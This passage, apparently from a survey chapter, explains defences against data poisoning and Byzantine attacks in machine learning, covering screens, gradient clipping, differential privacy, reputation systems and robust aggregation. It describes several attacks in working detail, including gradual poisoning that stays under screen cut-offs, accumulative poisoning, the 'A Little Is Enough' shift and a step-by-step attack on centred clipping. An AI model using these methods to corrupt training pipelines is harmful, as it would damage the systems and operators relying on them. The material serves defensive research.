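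These results make the slab test a good default for simple classifiers with two well-separated classes. The guarantee covers only attempts to push the classifier the wrong way along one line, and an attacker may settle for moving it in another direction. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks and attacks on individual test cases for future work.

### A recent test on a malware pipeline

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, screen incoming files before a malware detector retrains on them. The attacker adds pieces of harmless files to malicious ones, hoping the malicious files will enter the training set labelled "harmless". Three models, trained on data set aside for the purpose, examine each file's bytes, its text and libraries, and its structure. The file enters the training set only if all three agree on it.

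The screen removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of clean ones. The model that examines structure caught 94.2% of those altered files by itself, so the other two models added little against this attack.

Without the screen, the subtlest alteration, adding two items to a file's list of imported functions, cut the share of malware the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. The heaviest alteration cut it only to 93.1%, despite a larger dose of poison. Much of the apparent damage from the subtlest alteration may come from a rise in the detector's alarm threshold from 0.60 to 0.79, which an operator could reverse. False alarms fell from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector's overall ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. Dolejš and colleagues tested only a single round of poisoning, so their results don't show how well the screen would work against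 an attacker who returned after every retraining.

### How a gradual attack gets past a screen

An attacker who knows the cut-off can stay just inside it. The attack on Kloft and Laskov's centroid used only points that the detector accepted. Reject On Negative Impact has the same weakness. Training on an ordinary spam message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by up to 4.4, so a poisoned message that reduces it by 3 looks normal, however many such messages the attacker sends. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presents attacks designed to evade several published screens, including the distance and slab tests.

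*TraceGuard* (2026) argues that once a defence treats some feature as a sign of poisoning, a capable attacker can design poison without it. It suggests looking instead for properties that the attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. This makes sense for backdoors, which depend on a shared pattern. It is harder to apply to a gradual attack, where each input may only need to lean slightly in one direction, as many legitimate inputs do.

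Retraining on accepted data makes the problem worse. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) attacked a neural network that monitors sensor readings in an industrial plant. The operator periodically retrains it using only readings that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor might, for instance, want to make a full tank overflow by reporting a very low water level. One of the paper's algorithms shifts a false reading toward the planned one until it would raise an alarm, then adds the last accepted reading to the training data. After retraining, the algorithm continues from that reading. It stops when the detector accepts the planned false reading and still raises no alarms on normal data.

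Kravchik and colleagues showed that gradual poisoning works on both artificial and real plant data, although they assumed an attacker who knows the detector's internal parameters and retraining schedule. The detector learned only from readings that raised no alarm, which limited how far the attacker could shift it at each step but not how far in total.

### A fixed screen or a refitted one

One remedy is to fit the screen once, on a *trusted reference* that the attacker could not alter, and never update it. For the centroid detector, this lowers the upper bound on average displacement only from 0.053 to 0.050 radii when the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, but halves it when the attacker supplies 50%.

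For classifiers, the difference can be much larger. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their test on handwritten 1s and 7s with class averages computed from the poisoned data. The screen still worked with 5% added poison or less, but with 30% the error reached 40%, compared with at most 4% when the screen used the true averages. The attack put most of its poison in one place, which shifted one class average and turned the line between the averages. The slab turned with that line and let in examples that the original slab would have rejected.

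Retraining doesn't always help the attacker. When Yang and colleagues retrained CADE on poisoned files, adding more of them sometimes made the attack less successful. The network has to keep different files distinguishable, so as the space near the harmless average filled up, it moved the poisoned files further from that average. The effect was strongest in networks that summarize each file in very few numbers, so an operator could not count on it.

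A fixed screen works best when normal data changes slowly, or when the attacker could control a large share of the inputs for a while. Its weakness is concept drift. In the 100-dimensional example, if the true average of a class moves 1 unit along the line, a fixed slab that used to keep 95% of that class keeps only half. It discards the points furthest in the direction of the move, so a model trained on the rest lags behind the change. Kravchik and colleagues cite a test plant where drift between two recordings made a detector trained on the earlier one useless.

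Refitting makes more sense when data changes that fast and the attacker's share is reliably small. The operator can reduce the risk by refitting only on inputs that someone has checked independently, such as a random sample that staff label by hand. The sample must come from all incoming data, including what the old screen rejected, or the new screen will repeat the old one's mistakes. If nobody can check enough data to keep up with the drift, the operator has to accept some unchecked inputs and limit how much each one can change the model.

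## Limiting the influence of each update and each source

An operator who has to train on unchecked inputs can limit their influence in two ways. An *update cap* limits how much any one input, update or source can change the learner. This protects against a few very strong inputs, such as a forged document that would otherwise settle a question by itself. An *evidence threshold* makes the learner ignore any signal below a set strength, which protects against many weak inputs, but only if the attacker cannot make them stronger.

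### Two hundred weak items

Suppose a learner gives a claim odds of 1 to 1,000. It stores the natural logarithm of the odds, here −6.9, because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Next, 200 items arrive, each adding 0.05. Each item is only about 5% more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, so none of them looks remarkable. Together they add 10, which raises the log-odds to 3.1, or about 22 to 1 in favour of the claim.

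| Rule | What the attacker sends | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 items of 0.05 | 22 to 1 in favour |
| Threshold of 0.1 per item | 200 items of 0.05 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Threshold of 0.1 per item | 91 items of 0.11 | 22 to 1 in favour |
| Cap of 1 per source | 200 items of 0.05 from one source | 1 to 368 |
| Cap of 1 per source | 20 items of 0.05 from each of ten identities | 22 to 1 in favour |

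The threshold stops the original attack completely, but an attacker can get past it with slightly stronger items, and then needs fewer than half as many. It also does harm when the items are honest. If 200 people really made independent observations, the learner should reach odds of 22 to 1, but with the threshold it stays at 1 to 1,000.

The cap per source corrects the underlying mistake of treating items from the same source as independent. They may all have the same cause, such as the source's wish to promote the claim. If there is a 37% chance that the source would have sent them whether or not the claim was true, no number of items from it can justify multiplying the odds by more than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, which limits the change in log-odds to 1. The same reasoning applies to a group of accounts that one person might control, but the learner has to know which accounts belong together.

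The cap also has to cover everything a source has ever sent about the claim. If it resets every day, a single source can raise the claim's probability above 50% within a week.

### Clipping a model's updates

Neural networks have a similar cap called gradient clipping. For each batch of training data, the system computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how small changes to the parameters would affect the error on that batch. Training moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error, and a very large gradient moves them a long way. Clipping shortens any gradient *g* that is longer than a bound *η*:

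clipped gradient = *g* × min(1, *η*/‖*g*‖)

Clipping with a bound of 10 scales the gradient (30, 40), which has length 50, down to (6, 8) without changing its direction. Some systems instead limit each component separately, and some distributed systems limit the gradient's distance from a past average rather than from zero.

If a system adds up the gradients from all sources and clips only the total, one very large poisoned gradient still determines the direction of the update. Clipping each source's gradient before adding them prevents this.

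In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, clipping gradients to a norm of 10 prevents any update from moving the parameters by more than 1 unit. A thousand updates in the same direction can still move them by up to 1,000 units. Like the long window in Kloft and Laskov's detector, clipping slows a gradual attack but doesn't limit the total movement. The distance moved also doesn't show how much damage the attacker has prepared.

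### Making a model fragile before the final batch

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with a long preparatory phase and a final update from a single batch. The preparation barely affects accuracy but makes the model so fragile that the final update ruins it.

In normal training, an update that reduces the error on one batch usually reduces it on other data too, because the two gradients point in roughly the same direction. For a small step, the change in error on other data is approximately

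−*β* × (gradient on other data · gradient on the new batch)

where *β* is the learning rate and the dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The attacker wants to bring the parameters to a point where this product is strongly negative, so that learning from the final batch increases the error on everything else. Each preparatory update combines two directions. One reduces the error as ordinary training would, and the other pushes the product down. An operator who watches only accuracy sees no reason to stop.

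Pang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated federated learning, in which many devices send updates to a central server, and clipped the gradients to a length of 10. The model's accuracy was 83.38% after 20,000 clean updates and 82.09% after a further 1,000 preparatory updates, which made up less than 5% of the total. Then a single update on a batch of clean images cut its accuracy to 27.66%. Screening that batch could not have found anything wrong with the images.

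The table compares this attack with one that skips the preparation and sends a single poisoned batch. It shows accuracy after the final update, with each attack at a single strength.

| Maximum gradient length | Poisoned batch, no preparation | Clean batch after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

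Clipping updates at a bound of 1 makes the direct attack harmless, but the prepared attack still lowers the model's accuracy by about 14 points. A bound of 0.1 prevents most of the damage, although a version of the attack that put four times as much weight on fragility reduced accuracy to 76.55%. Clipping this tightly also slows ordinary learning.

Limiting each number in an update separately gave less protection in a test on handwritten digits. With a limit of 0.1 per number, the direct attack left accuracy at 98.28%, but the prepared attack cut it to 51.28%. In a model with a million parameters, this limit still allows an update of length 100.

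These results assume a powerful attacker, who can see the model and write the updates directly. Attackers who could only make faint changes to the training images did much less damage. The final update lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points when they altered every image in the preparatory batches, and by 2 to 6 points when they altered a tenth of the images. In federated learning, an attacker who controls only some devices can in theory choose their updates so that the total across all devices is the one the attacker wants. But the attacker would have to know what the other devices will send, and might need larger updates than clipping allows.

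*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) proposes running each new example through both the current model and an earlier saved one. The difference between the two outputs distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones better than the examples themselves do. The method uses this difference to find suspicious examples and corrects them before training on them.

### Differential privacy as a limit on many inputs together

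Unlike clipping, differential privacy guarantees a limit on what a group of poisoned inputs can achieve, at least if the group is small. Researchers developed it to protect personal data by adding enough randomness to a computation that it is hard to tell from the result whether it used a particular person's record. This also limits how much any one record, including a poisoned one, can affect what a system learns.

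Formally, a learner is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one item, and any set *S* of possible models,

P(model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(model from *D*′ is in *S*)

Changing one item can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^*ε*. Changing *k* items amounts to changing one item *k* times, so the limit becomes e^(*kε*).

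Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let *J* be the attacker's expected cost, for example the average squared distance between the model the system learns and the one the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make *J* small by changing up to *k* items, but

*J*(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−*kε*) × *J*(clean data)

With *ε* = 0.1, one poisoned item can reduce *J* by at most 10%, and ten can reduce it by at most 63%. For a hundred items the limit is 99.995%, which gives almost no protection. An attacker needs at least 7 items to halve *J* and at least 47 to reduce it by 99%.

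The guarantee weakens for the same reason that the 200 weak items were so effective, which is that small effects accumulate. Each item can add as much as *ε* to the logarithm of a probability, so with *ε* = 0.05, 200 items can multiply the probability by e^10, or about 22,000. If training on clean data would produce a particular harmful model once in 1,000 runs, the guarantee no longer rules out that the poisoned data produces it every time.

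The protection depends on the number of poisoned items, *k*, rather than their share of the data. This is a problem for a system that never stops learning, because *k* can keep growing. A large dataset helps indirectly, since the operator can usually choose a smaller *ε* without losing much accuracy.

Most practical systems use a weaker version that adds a small constant *δ* to the right-hand side of the definition. Under this version, the protection can disappear entirely. If *ε* is 0.1, *δ* is one in 100,000 and *J* starts at half its maximum, Ma and colleagues' formula allows an attacker with 86 items to reduce *J* to zero.

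Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two kinds of private learner. The attacks worked when they altered enough items, but they achieved less than the formula allows, so either the real protection is better than the guarantee or stronger attacks exist.

For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient in a randomly chosen batch, sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise. The noise is large enough to hide the effect of one example, but *k* poisoned examples in the same batch can shift the update *k* times as far. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that an earlier analysis of DP-SGD did not account for this, and derives both a correction and a tighter guarantee. The guarantee still weakens as training goes on. Calculating it requires training many models, and the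 noise can make them less accurate.

An operator can apply the same definition to sources by counting everything one person contributes as a single item. A prolific user then gets no more influence than the guarantee allows for one item, and *k* becomes the number of identities the attacker controls.

### Influence that a source has to earn

The caps described so far treat a source with years of accurate contributions the same as a new account. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the Influence Limiter, an algorithm for recommender systems that ties each source's cap to its track record. They summarize it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

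Consider the recommendations made to one person, the target. Ratings of an item arrive one after another, and the system notes how far each one moves its prediction of whether the target will like the item. If the target later rates the item, the system can work out whether each rater's change made the prediction better or worse, and by how much. It adds up these gains and losses for every rater. When a rater next rates something, the system scales down the effect so that the worst possible harm is no more than

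the good the rater has done so far, net of any harm, + *c*/*n*

where *c* is the total damage the operator will tolerate and *n* is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand.

If *c* = 1 and *n* = 100, a newcomer may do harm of at most 0.01. Error here is the squared difference between the predicted probability that the target likes the item and the outcome, 1 or 0. The prediction is 0.5, and the newcomer's rating would move it to 0.9. If the target dislikes the item, that would raise the error from 0.25 to 0.81, far more than the limit allows, so the system moves the prediction only to 0.51. If the target likes the item, the error falls by about 0.01 and the rater's limit roughly doubles. After seven correct ratings of this kind, the eighth counts in full. An honest rater therefore loses some influence at the start, and Resnick and Sami proved that any equally robust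 system must discard some honest information.

No identity can ever do more than *c*/*n* of net damage, so *n* identities together can do at most *c*, however many honest raters there are. If the operator set *n* to 100 and the attacker creates 1,000 identities, the limit rises from *c* to 10*c*.

An attacker can still build up credit by behaving well and then use it to cause harm. The algorithm permits this because the harm only cancels the earlier good. That is reasonable for overall accuracy, but the good and the harm may affect different items. A company that cares about one product could earn credit by rating popular films and use all of it on that product. Resnick and Sami chose to limit the net damage rather than the damage to any single item because this lets accurate raters gain influence over time.

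### Harm that arrives later

Resnick and Sami acknowledge a more serious gap. The algorithm counts only the immediate change a rating makes to a prediction, although the rating also affects how the system interprets later ones. For example, an attacker's accounts could give high ratings to both a good film and a bad one, so the recommender learns that people who like the first also like the second. When an honest person later praises the good film, the target's predicted rating for the bad one goes up, and the Influence Limiter penalizes the honest person for the error.

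Prediction markets have a similar weakness, since a trader can mislead other traders and profit from their mistakes. Resnick and Sami think the danger is greater in recommender systems, where the attacker often knows the algorithm and can predict how it will respond.

Pang and colleagues' attack has the same structure. The preparatory updates do almost no immediate harm, and the model collapses when it trains on a clean batch. A system that scored each source by the immediate effect of its updates would attribute almost no harm to the attacker and would attribute the collapse to whoever supplied the clean batch.

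Two other designs avoid this gap by limiting total losses over the whole period, including those that an attacker sets up in advance. Both require the system to make its decisions in a particular way, whereas the Influence Limiter can be added to an existing recommender.

### Trusting only the help that was needed

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence for news and file-sharing sites, where each item is either good or bad. The algorithm keeps a separate set of trust scores for each user it serves. Every voter starts with zero trust, because with any positive starting amount, an attacker could do unlimited harm by creating more identities. A probation period would not prevent this, because if voters gained trust after ten correct votes, each fake identity would vote correctly ten times and then cheat.

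If the voters for some item have enough trust between them, the algorithm recommends that item. Otherwise it recommends one at random. When a random choice turns out to be good, the algorithm doubles the trust of the people who voted for it and divides a small fixed amount among those who had none. When any recommended item turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust. Nobody gains trust when an item that already had enough trusted support turns out to be good, so sybils cannot build a reputation by voting for such items.

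Yu and colleagues criticize giving most of the credit to the earliest voters, because sybils can rush to vote for items that are obviously going to be popular. This objection applies to the Influence Limiter, which credits whoever moves the prediction first. DSybil has a related weakness, because sybils can vote for good items to deny honest voters the chance to gain trust, but Yu and colleagues' proof accounts for this tactic.

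They show that the expected number of bad recommendations grows no faster than *D* log *M*, where *M* is the largest number of sybils voting on any one item and *D* is the number of honest, like-minded users whose votes together cover a large part of the good items. Multiplying the number of sybils by ten therefore adds only a fixed amount to this bound. On real sites, *D* tends to be small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes.

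In tests based on a year of data from the news site Digg, each story had an average of about 1,239 honest voters and up to 10 billion sybils (fake identities). About 12% of recommendations were bad, or 4% if the user had been using the system for a month before the attack. An attacker would need about a million hijacked computers to cast votes from 10 billion sybils if the site made every identity solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week.

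The method depends on users trying the items and recognizing the bad ones. That is easy with a corrupted song file, but much harder with a false factual claim.

### Christiano's reputation protocol

DSybil and the Influence Limiter both learn which sources to trust by seeing them repeatedly. But in a very large community, two people may meet only once and have no contacts in common. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014; published 2016) addresses this case.

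Two of the community's *N* users meet in each round and decide whether to interact. If they do, each gains or loses up to *ρ*. A central planner keeps a table of the probability that each pair should interact, starting at 1 for every pair. After each result, a learning algorithm lowers some of these probabilities and raises others, including those of pairs who have never met. The proof requires these changes to be small.

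Now take any group of honest users who follow the protocol. After *T* rounds, their expected total payoff falls short of what they would have earned by dealing only with each other by at most a constant times

*ρ* × (*N* × *T*²)^(1/3)

If *k* is the number of rounds per user, *T*/*N*, each additional dishonest user does at most about *ρk*^(2/3) of total damage to the honest ones. Ignoring the constant, this bound rises from 100*ρ* to 400*ρ* when *k* rises from 1,000 to 8,000, so the bound per round halves. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the damage per dishonest user below the order of *ρk*^(1/2), because honest users need that much bad experience to identify the dishonest ones statistically.

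The Influence Limiter's fixed limit is stronger, but it counts only immediate harm and needs repeated feedback on the same raters. Christiano's protocol works with much less information and can also decide whether users should try items such as films or restaurants. It assumes that users can verify who they are dealing with, and it does not stop anyone from opening many accounts. If only 1% of users are honest, the limit on each honest user's loss is a hundred times what it would be if everyone were honest. The protocol also relies on central computation and does not guarantee that following it is in honest users' own interest.

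### Making identities expensive

In all of these designs, the limit on the damage rises with the number of identities, though at different rates. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) concludes that rate limits work only if identities cost something. Prost also cites two older results. The first is that, under realistic assumptions, nobody can prevent sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities. The second is that no reputation rule that treats all identities alike can be sybil-proof, although some rules that measure reputation from a particular starting point can.

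The target's own ratings provide such a starting point in the Influence Limiter, as does the user's own experience in DSybil. Another option is to start from a few accounts the operator already trusts and let people vouch for each other. *Solidago* (2022) does this with an algorithm called LipschiTrust, which limits the total effect of one user's vouches to

*β*/(1 − *β*) × the trust that user would have without them

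where *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust passes from one person to the next. With *β* = 0.8, someone with a trust of 0.5 can add at most 2 units in total. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other, and start with no trust, gain nothing. The attacker has to obtain trust from outside the group, perhaps by deceiving or bribing a real user.

An operator can also limit each voter's effect on the final result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) requires that no score change by more than a fixed amount *L* when any one voter is removed, so *k* voters can change a score by at most *kL*. This limit matters most for items that only a few honest people have rated, because a newcomer could greatly change an ordinary average.

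Making fake accounts harder to create does not stop a group of real people from coordinating. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) used data from a large video-sharing site to study recommenders that use "Not Interested" clicks to limit unwanted content. A coordinated 1% of users could reduce a standard measure of recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%, with little or no knowledge of the algorithm. These recommenders guarantee a limit on unwanted content across all users together, so one group's clicks affect what others see. Giving each user a separate guarantee reduced the harm.

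## Combining many sources so that a minority cannot steer the result

An operator can also let every source contribute and combine the contributions using a rule that limits how far a minority can move the result. Researchers call this robust aggregation, and ANTIDOTE applied the same principle when it replaced variance with the median absolute deviation. Most research concerns distributed training, in which many participants train one model together. In each round, a server sends everyone the current model. Each participant computes a gradient on a small random batch of its own data and sends the gradient back, and the server combines all the gradients into a single update. In federated learning, the data stays on the participants' devices, so the server cannot screen it and sees only the updates they send.

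A plain average gives no protection. If 99 participants report 1 and the last reports −1,000, the average is about −9. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out that one such participant can ruin a training run. Researchers call participants who may send anything *Byzantine*, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

### Four rules that resist extreme values

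Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the updates, each a list with one number per parameter, and let *m* be the number of attackers. The most common replacements for the average are:

- **Coordinate-wise median**, which takes the median of each parameter separately:

  result for parameter *j* = median(*x*₁ⱼ, …, *x*ₙⱼ)

- **Trimmed mean**, which sorts the *n* values for each parameter, drops the *k* smallest and the *k* largest, and averages the rest:

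  result for parameter *j* = (sum of the remaining values) / (*n* − 2*k*)

- **Geometric median**, the point *y* with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

  result = the *y* that minimizes ‖*y* − *x*₁‖ + … + ‖*y* − *x*ₙ‖

- **Krum**, which scores each update by its squared distances to its *n* − *m* − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others:

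  score of *x*ᵢ = sum of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² over those neighbours

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ a lot. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values for every parameter are zero. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

A minority of attackers cannot shift any of these results arbitrarily far, as long as the trimmed mean drops at least *m* values from each end and Krum has at least 2*m* + 3 participants. Many people prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of just one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with bounds that are never worse than Krum's.

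### A small shift in every round

These guarantees limit how far an attacker can move the result in one round. A time-coupled attack pushes the result in the same direction every round, by an amount too small to distinguish from that round's noise.

Suppose 100 participants each report how much to change one parameter. The right change is +0.1, but honest reports scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, because each participant has looked at only a small batch. Twenty attackers all report −0.3, which is 0.4 below the honest mean. This value isn't suspicious, because about a third of the honest reports are lower.

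Half of the 100 reports lie below the median. Twenty of those 50 come from attackers, so only 30 of the 80 honest reports, or 37.5%, lie below it. In a bell curve, the point with 37.5% of values below it is 0.32 standard deviations under the mean. The median therefore moves from +0.1 to about −0.22, and the model learns the opposite of what the honest data supports. The 20 attackers cannot move the median any further by sending more extreme reports, but they have already moved it by about three times the size of the signal.

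A single round would not reveal the attack, because the median also fluctuates by about 0.14 from round to round by chance. Over 100 rounds, these fluctuations mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1.4 in either direction, while the shifted medians add up to about −22 instead of +10.

We can also calculate the effect of the same attack under the other rules. The figures for the geometric median and Krum are for a model with many parameters, where the attackers shift every parameter by 0.4.

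| Rule | Shift per round | Resulting update (correct value +0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 from each end | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Geometric median | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| Krum | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The trimmed mean drops the 20 lowest and 20 highest reports, all of them honest, so the attackers' share of the remaining reports rises from a fifth to a third. Krum does worst because the malicious updates are the most central, so it picks one and applies all of it. Two honest updates each contain their own random errors, so the squared distance between them averages 2 per parameter. A malicious update contains only the shift and no random error, so its squared distance from an honest one averages 1 + 0.4² = 1.16.

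Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) introduced this attack in *A Little Is Enough*, and the rules ranked in much the same order in their experiments. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with about 20% of participants malicious and every parameter shifted by one standard deviation. Accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. The attack reduced it by 28% of its value under plain averaging, 45% under a form of trimmed mean, 52% under a rule called Bulyan and 66% under Krum. With only 5% of participants malicious, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*m* updates and then takes their trimmed mean. If all the malicious updates are selected, as tends to happen here, they make up a much larger share of the selected updates than of the whole group.

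Averaging did best because the honest majority dilutes a small shift. But it is still not a safe choice. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker unsure of the server's rule could have one participant send huge values, in case the server averages, and use the rest for the hidden shift.

To choose the size of the shift, the attacker works out how many honest reports must lie further out for the malicious value to become the median. With 24 attackers among 50 participants, 2 honest reports must lie further out. Baruch and colleagues pick the value that 2 in 50 reports exceed, which is 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. But only 26 of the reports are honest, so the calculation should use 2 in 26, which gives about 1.43. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) states the formula in this corrected form. The attacker does not need to see other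 participants' updates, because the controlled devices can first compute honest gradients and estimate the mean and spread from those.

Özfatura and colleagues also tested whether accumulation causes the damage. They attacked a trimmed mean with shifts of the usual size but reversed the direction every round, and training converged normally. In the ordinary attack, successive shifts point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical directions). Nobody designed them to align, but they do because the attacker computes each shift from the spread of the honest updates, which changes slowly during training.

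### Why a rule without memory keeps an error

A better median would not solve this. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem affects every method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. More precisely, the theorem covers any method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the participants' names separately in each round. For any such method there is a training problem on which, however long training lasts, the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least

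a constant × *v* *σ*² / *μ*

where *v* is the attacker's share, *σ*² is the variance of an honest gradient and *μ* is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises on either side of its minimum. Curvature matters because on a flat loss surface a small error in the gradient moves the apparent minimum a long way.

The proof describes two worlds that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 100 participants, of whom attackers can make up to 20%, and the variance and curvature are both 1. In the honest world there are no attackers, and the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.18. Participants usually send gradients that point towards 0, but about one time in 30 a participant randomly draws data that produces a gradient of size 5.5, pulling the parameter upwards. Averaged over all the gradients, these rare ones contribute a pull of 0.18. In the attacked world the best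 value is 0, and every honest gradient points there. The attackers send the large gradients, as many in each round as chance would have produced in the honest world.

In both cases, the server receives about three large gradients and 97 ordinary ones per round. A method that ignores which source sent each gradient must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The best values for the two cases are *σ*√(*v*/6)/*μ* apart. The loss grows with the curvature times the square of that distance, which gives the *vσ*²/*μ* in the theorem.

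A server that kept records could tell the two worlds apart, because the large gradients come from different participants each time in the honest world but always from the same 20 in the attacked world. The proof needs enough attackers to imitate the rare gradients in every round, which means at least 4(1 + ln *t*) attackers over *t* rounds, or about 41 for ten thousand rounds.

### Momentum and centred clipping

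The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each participant to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

new momentum = *β* × old momentum + (1 − *β*) × new gradient

With *β* = 0.9 this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. An honest participant's random errors differ from round to round and partly cancel, so the standard deviation of honest reports settles at

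√((1 − *β*)/(1 + *β*)) × the original

which is about 0.23 in the example. A shift that always points the same way does not cancel. If the attackers keep reporting 0.4 below the honest mean, they are now 1.7 standard deviations out. The median still moves by 0.32 standard deviations, but that is now only 0.07, and the update is +0.03. The model learns in the right direction, at about a quarter of its normal speed. With *β* = 0.99 the shift falls to about 0.02, though the reports then reflect the last hundred rounds and respond slowly when the gradient changes.

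The server can apply a memoryless rule to these reports and the theorem still does not apply, because the reports contain each participant's history. In the proof's honest world, everyone's momentum would cluster near the same small upward pull. In the attacked world, 80 participants would report no such pull, and the attackers could not make them appear to.

For the combining step, Karimireddy and colleagues developed *centred clipping*. The server starts from the previous round's result *c* and limits how far each participant can pull away from it:

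new result = *c* + average of (*m*ᵢ − *c*) × min(1, *τ*/‖*m*ᵢ − *c*‖)

where *m*ᵢ is participant *i*'s momentum and *τ* is the clipping radius. If *τ* is 1 and 5 of 25 participants are malicious, together they can pull the result at most 0.2 away from *c*. Honest participants with unusual data still count, at reduced strength, whereas median-like rules can ignore rare classes altogether. The calculation is also cheap, since its cost grows in proportion to the number of participants, while Krum has to compare every pair.

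With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the permanent error disappears. Ignoring constants, the average squared gradient after *T* rounds is at most about

√((*σ*²/*T*) × (1/*n* + *v*))

which shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the attackers can only delay learning. The delay may be long. With 100 participants, a 20% share raises the term in the last bracket from 0.01 to 0.21, so by this formula the same accuracy takes 21 times as many rounds. Recruiting more participants barely helps, because 1/*n* shrinks but *v* does not.

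Karimireddy and colleagues tested five aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants. Five participants were malicious in the tests of the hidden-shift attack, reversed gradients and false labels, and eleven were malicious in the tests of *inner-product manipulation*, where attackers send a small negative multiple of the honest average. Without momentum, every rule, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the hidden-shift attack. Momentum generally improved all five rules, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Under the hidden-shift attack and inner-product manipulation, its accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers.

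All of this requires stable identities. If different participants can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes sybils harder to create.

Another way to use history is to add up each participant's deviations over many rounds and expel anyone whose total grows too large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) compares SafeguardSGD, a filter of this kind, with Krum and centred clipping in a small fire-recognition system. SafeguardSGD did not help against very weak attacks, which looked just like honest variation, but those attacks changed accuracy by no more than 0.001. Against stronger stealthy attacks, it did better than rules that use only one round at a time. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal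 risky because the server may expel an honest participant.

### An attack designed for centred clipping

The attacks in those tests were older than the defence. Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack specifically against centred clipping, called *relocated orthogonal perturbation*. It exploits two properties of the defence. The clipping centre is predictable, because anyone who receives two successive models and knows the learning rate can work out the last update, and clipping depends only on a report's distance from the centre, not its direction.

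Earlier attackers started from the current honest average and added their shift to it. The honest average has usually moved since the last round, so part of the distance that the server clips is just this honest movement, which leaves less room for the attack. The new attack starts from the clipping centre, so the whole permitted distance is available. It works as follows:

1. Recover the previous round's result, which is the clipping centre.
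2. Mix it with an estimate of the current honest average, in proportions of 90% to 10%.
3. Take a fixed list of ones and remove the part of it that points along this mixture, leaving a vector at right angles to it.
4. Scale that vector to a length of 1, add it to the clipping centre and send the result.

With a clipping radius of 1, the server does not shorten this report, and a smaller radius shortens it without changing its direction. The attack pushes the model sideways rather than directly against learning, and because step 3 begins with the same list every time, the sideways direction stays nearly the same. Momentum helps the attacker because it makes the server's updates change direction more slowly, which keeps the attacker's pushes aligned.

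Checking the angles of the reports would not expose the attackers either. With a momentum of 0.9 and a clipping radius of 0.1, the malicious reports had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous result, while the honest ones had only 0.2, so the honest reports looked more like outliers.

Özfatura and colleagues used 25 participants, 5 of them malicious, as in most of the earlier experiments. On CIFAR-10, with a momentum of 0.99, their attack reduced the accuracy of centred clipping by nearly 35%. The reduction was 40% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only 5% to 7% on an easier set of clothing images. The attack also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median, although it was not tuned for them.

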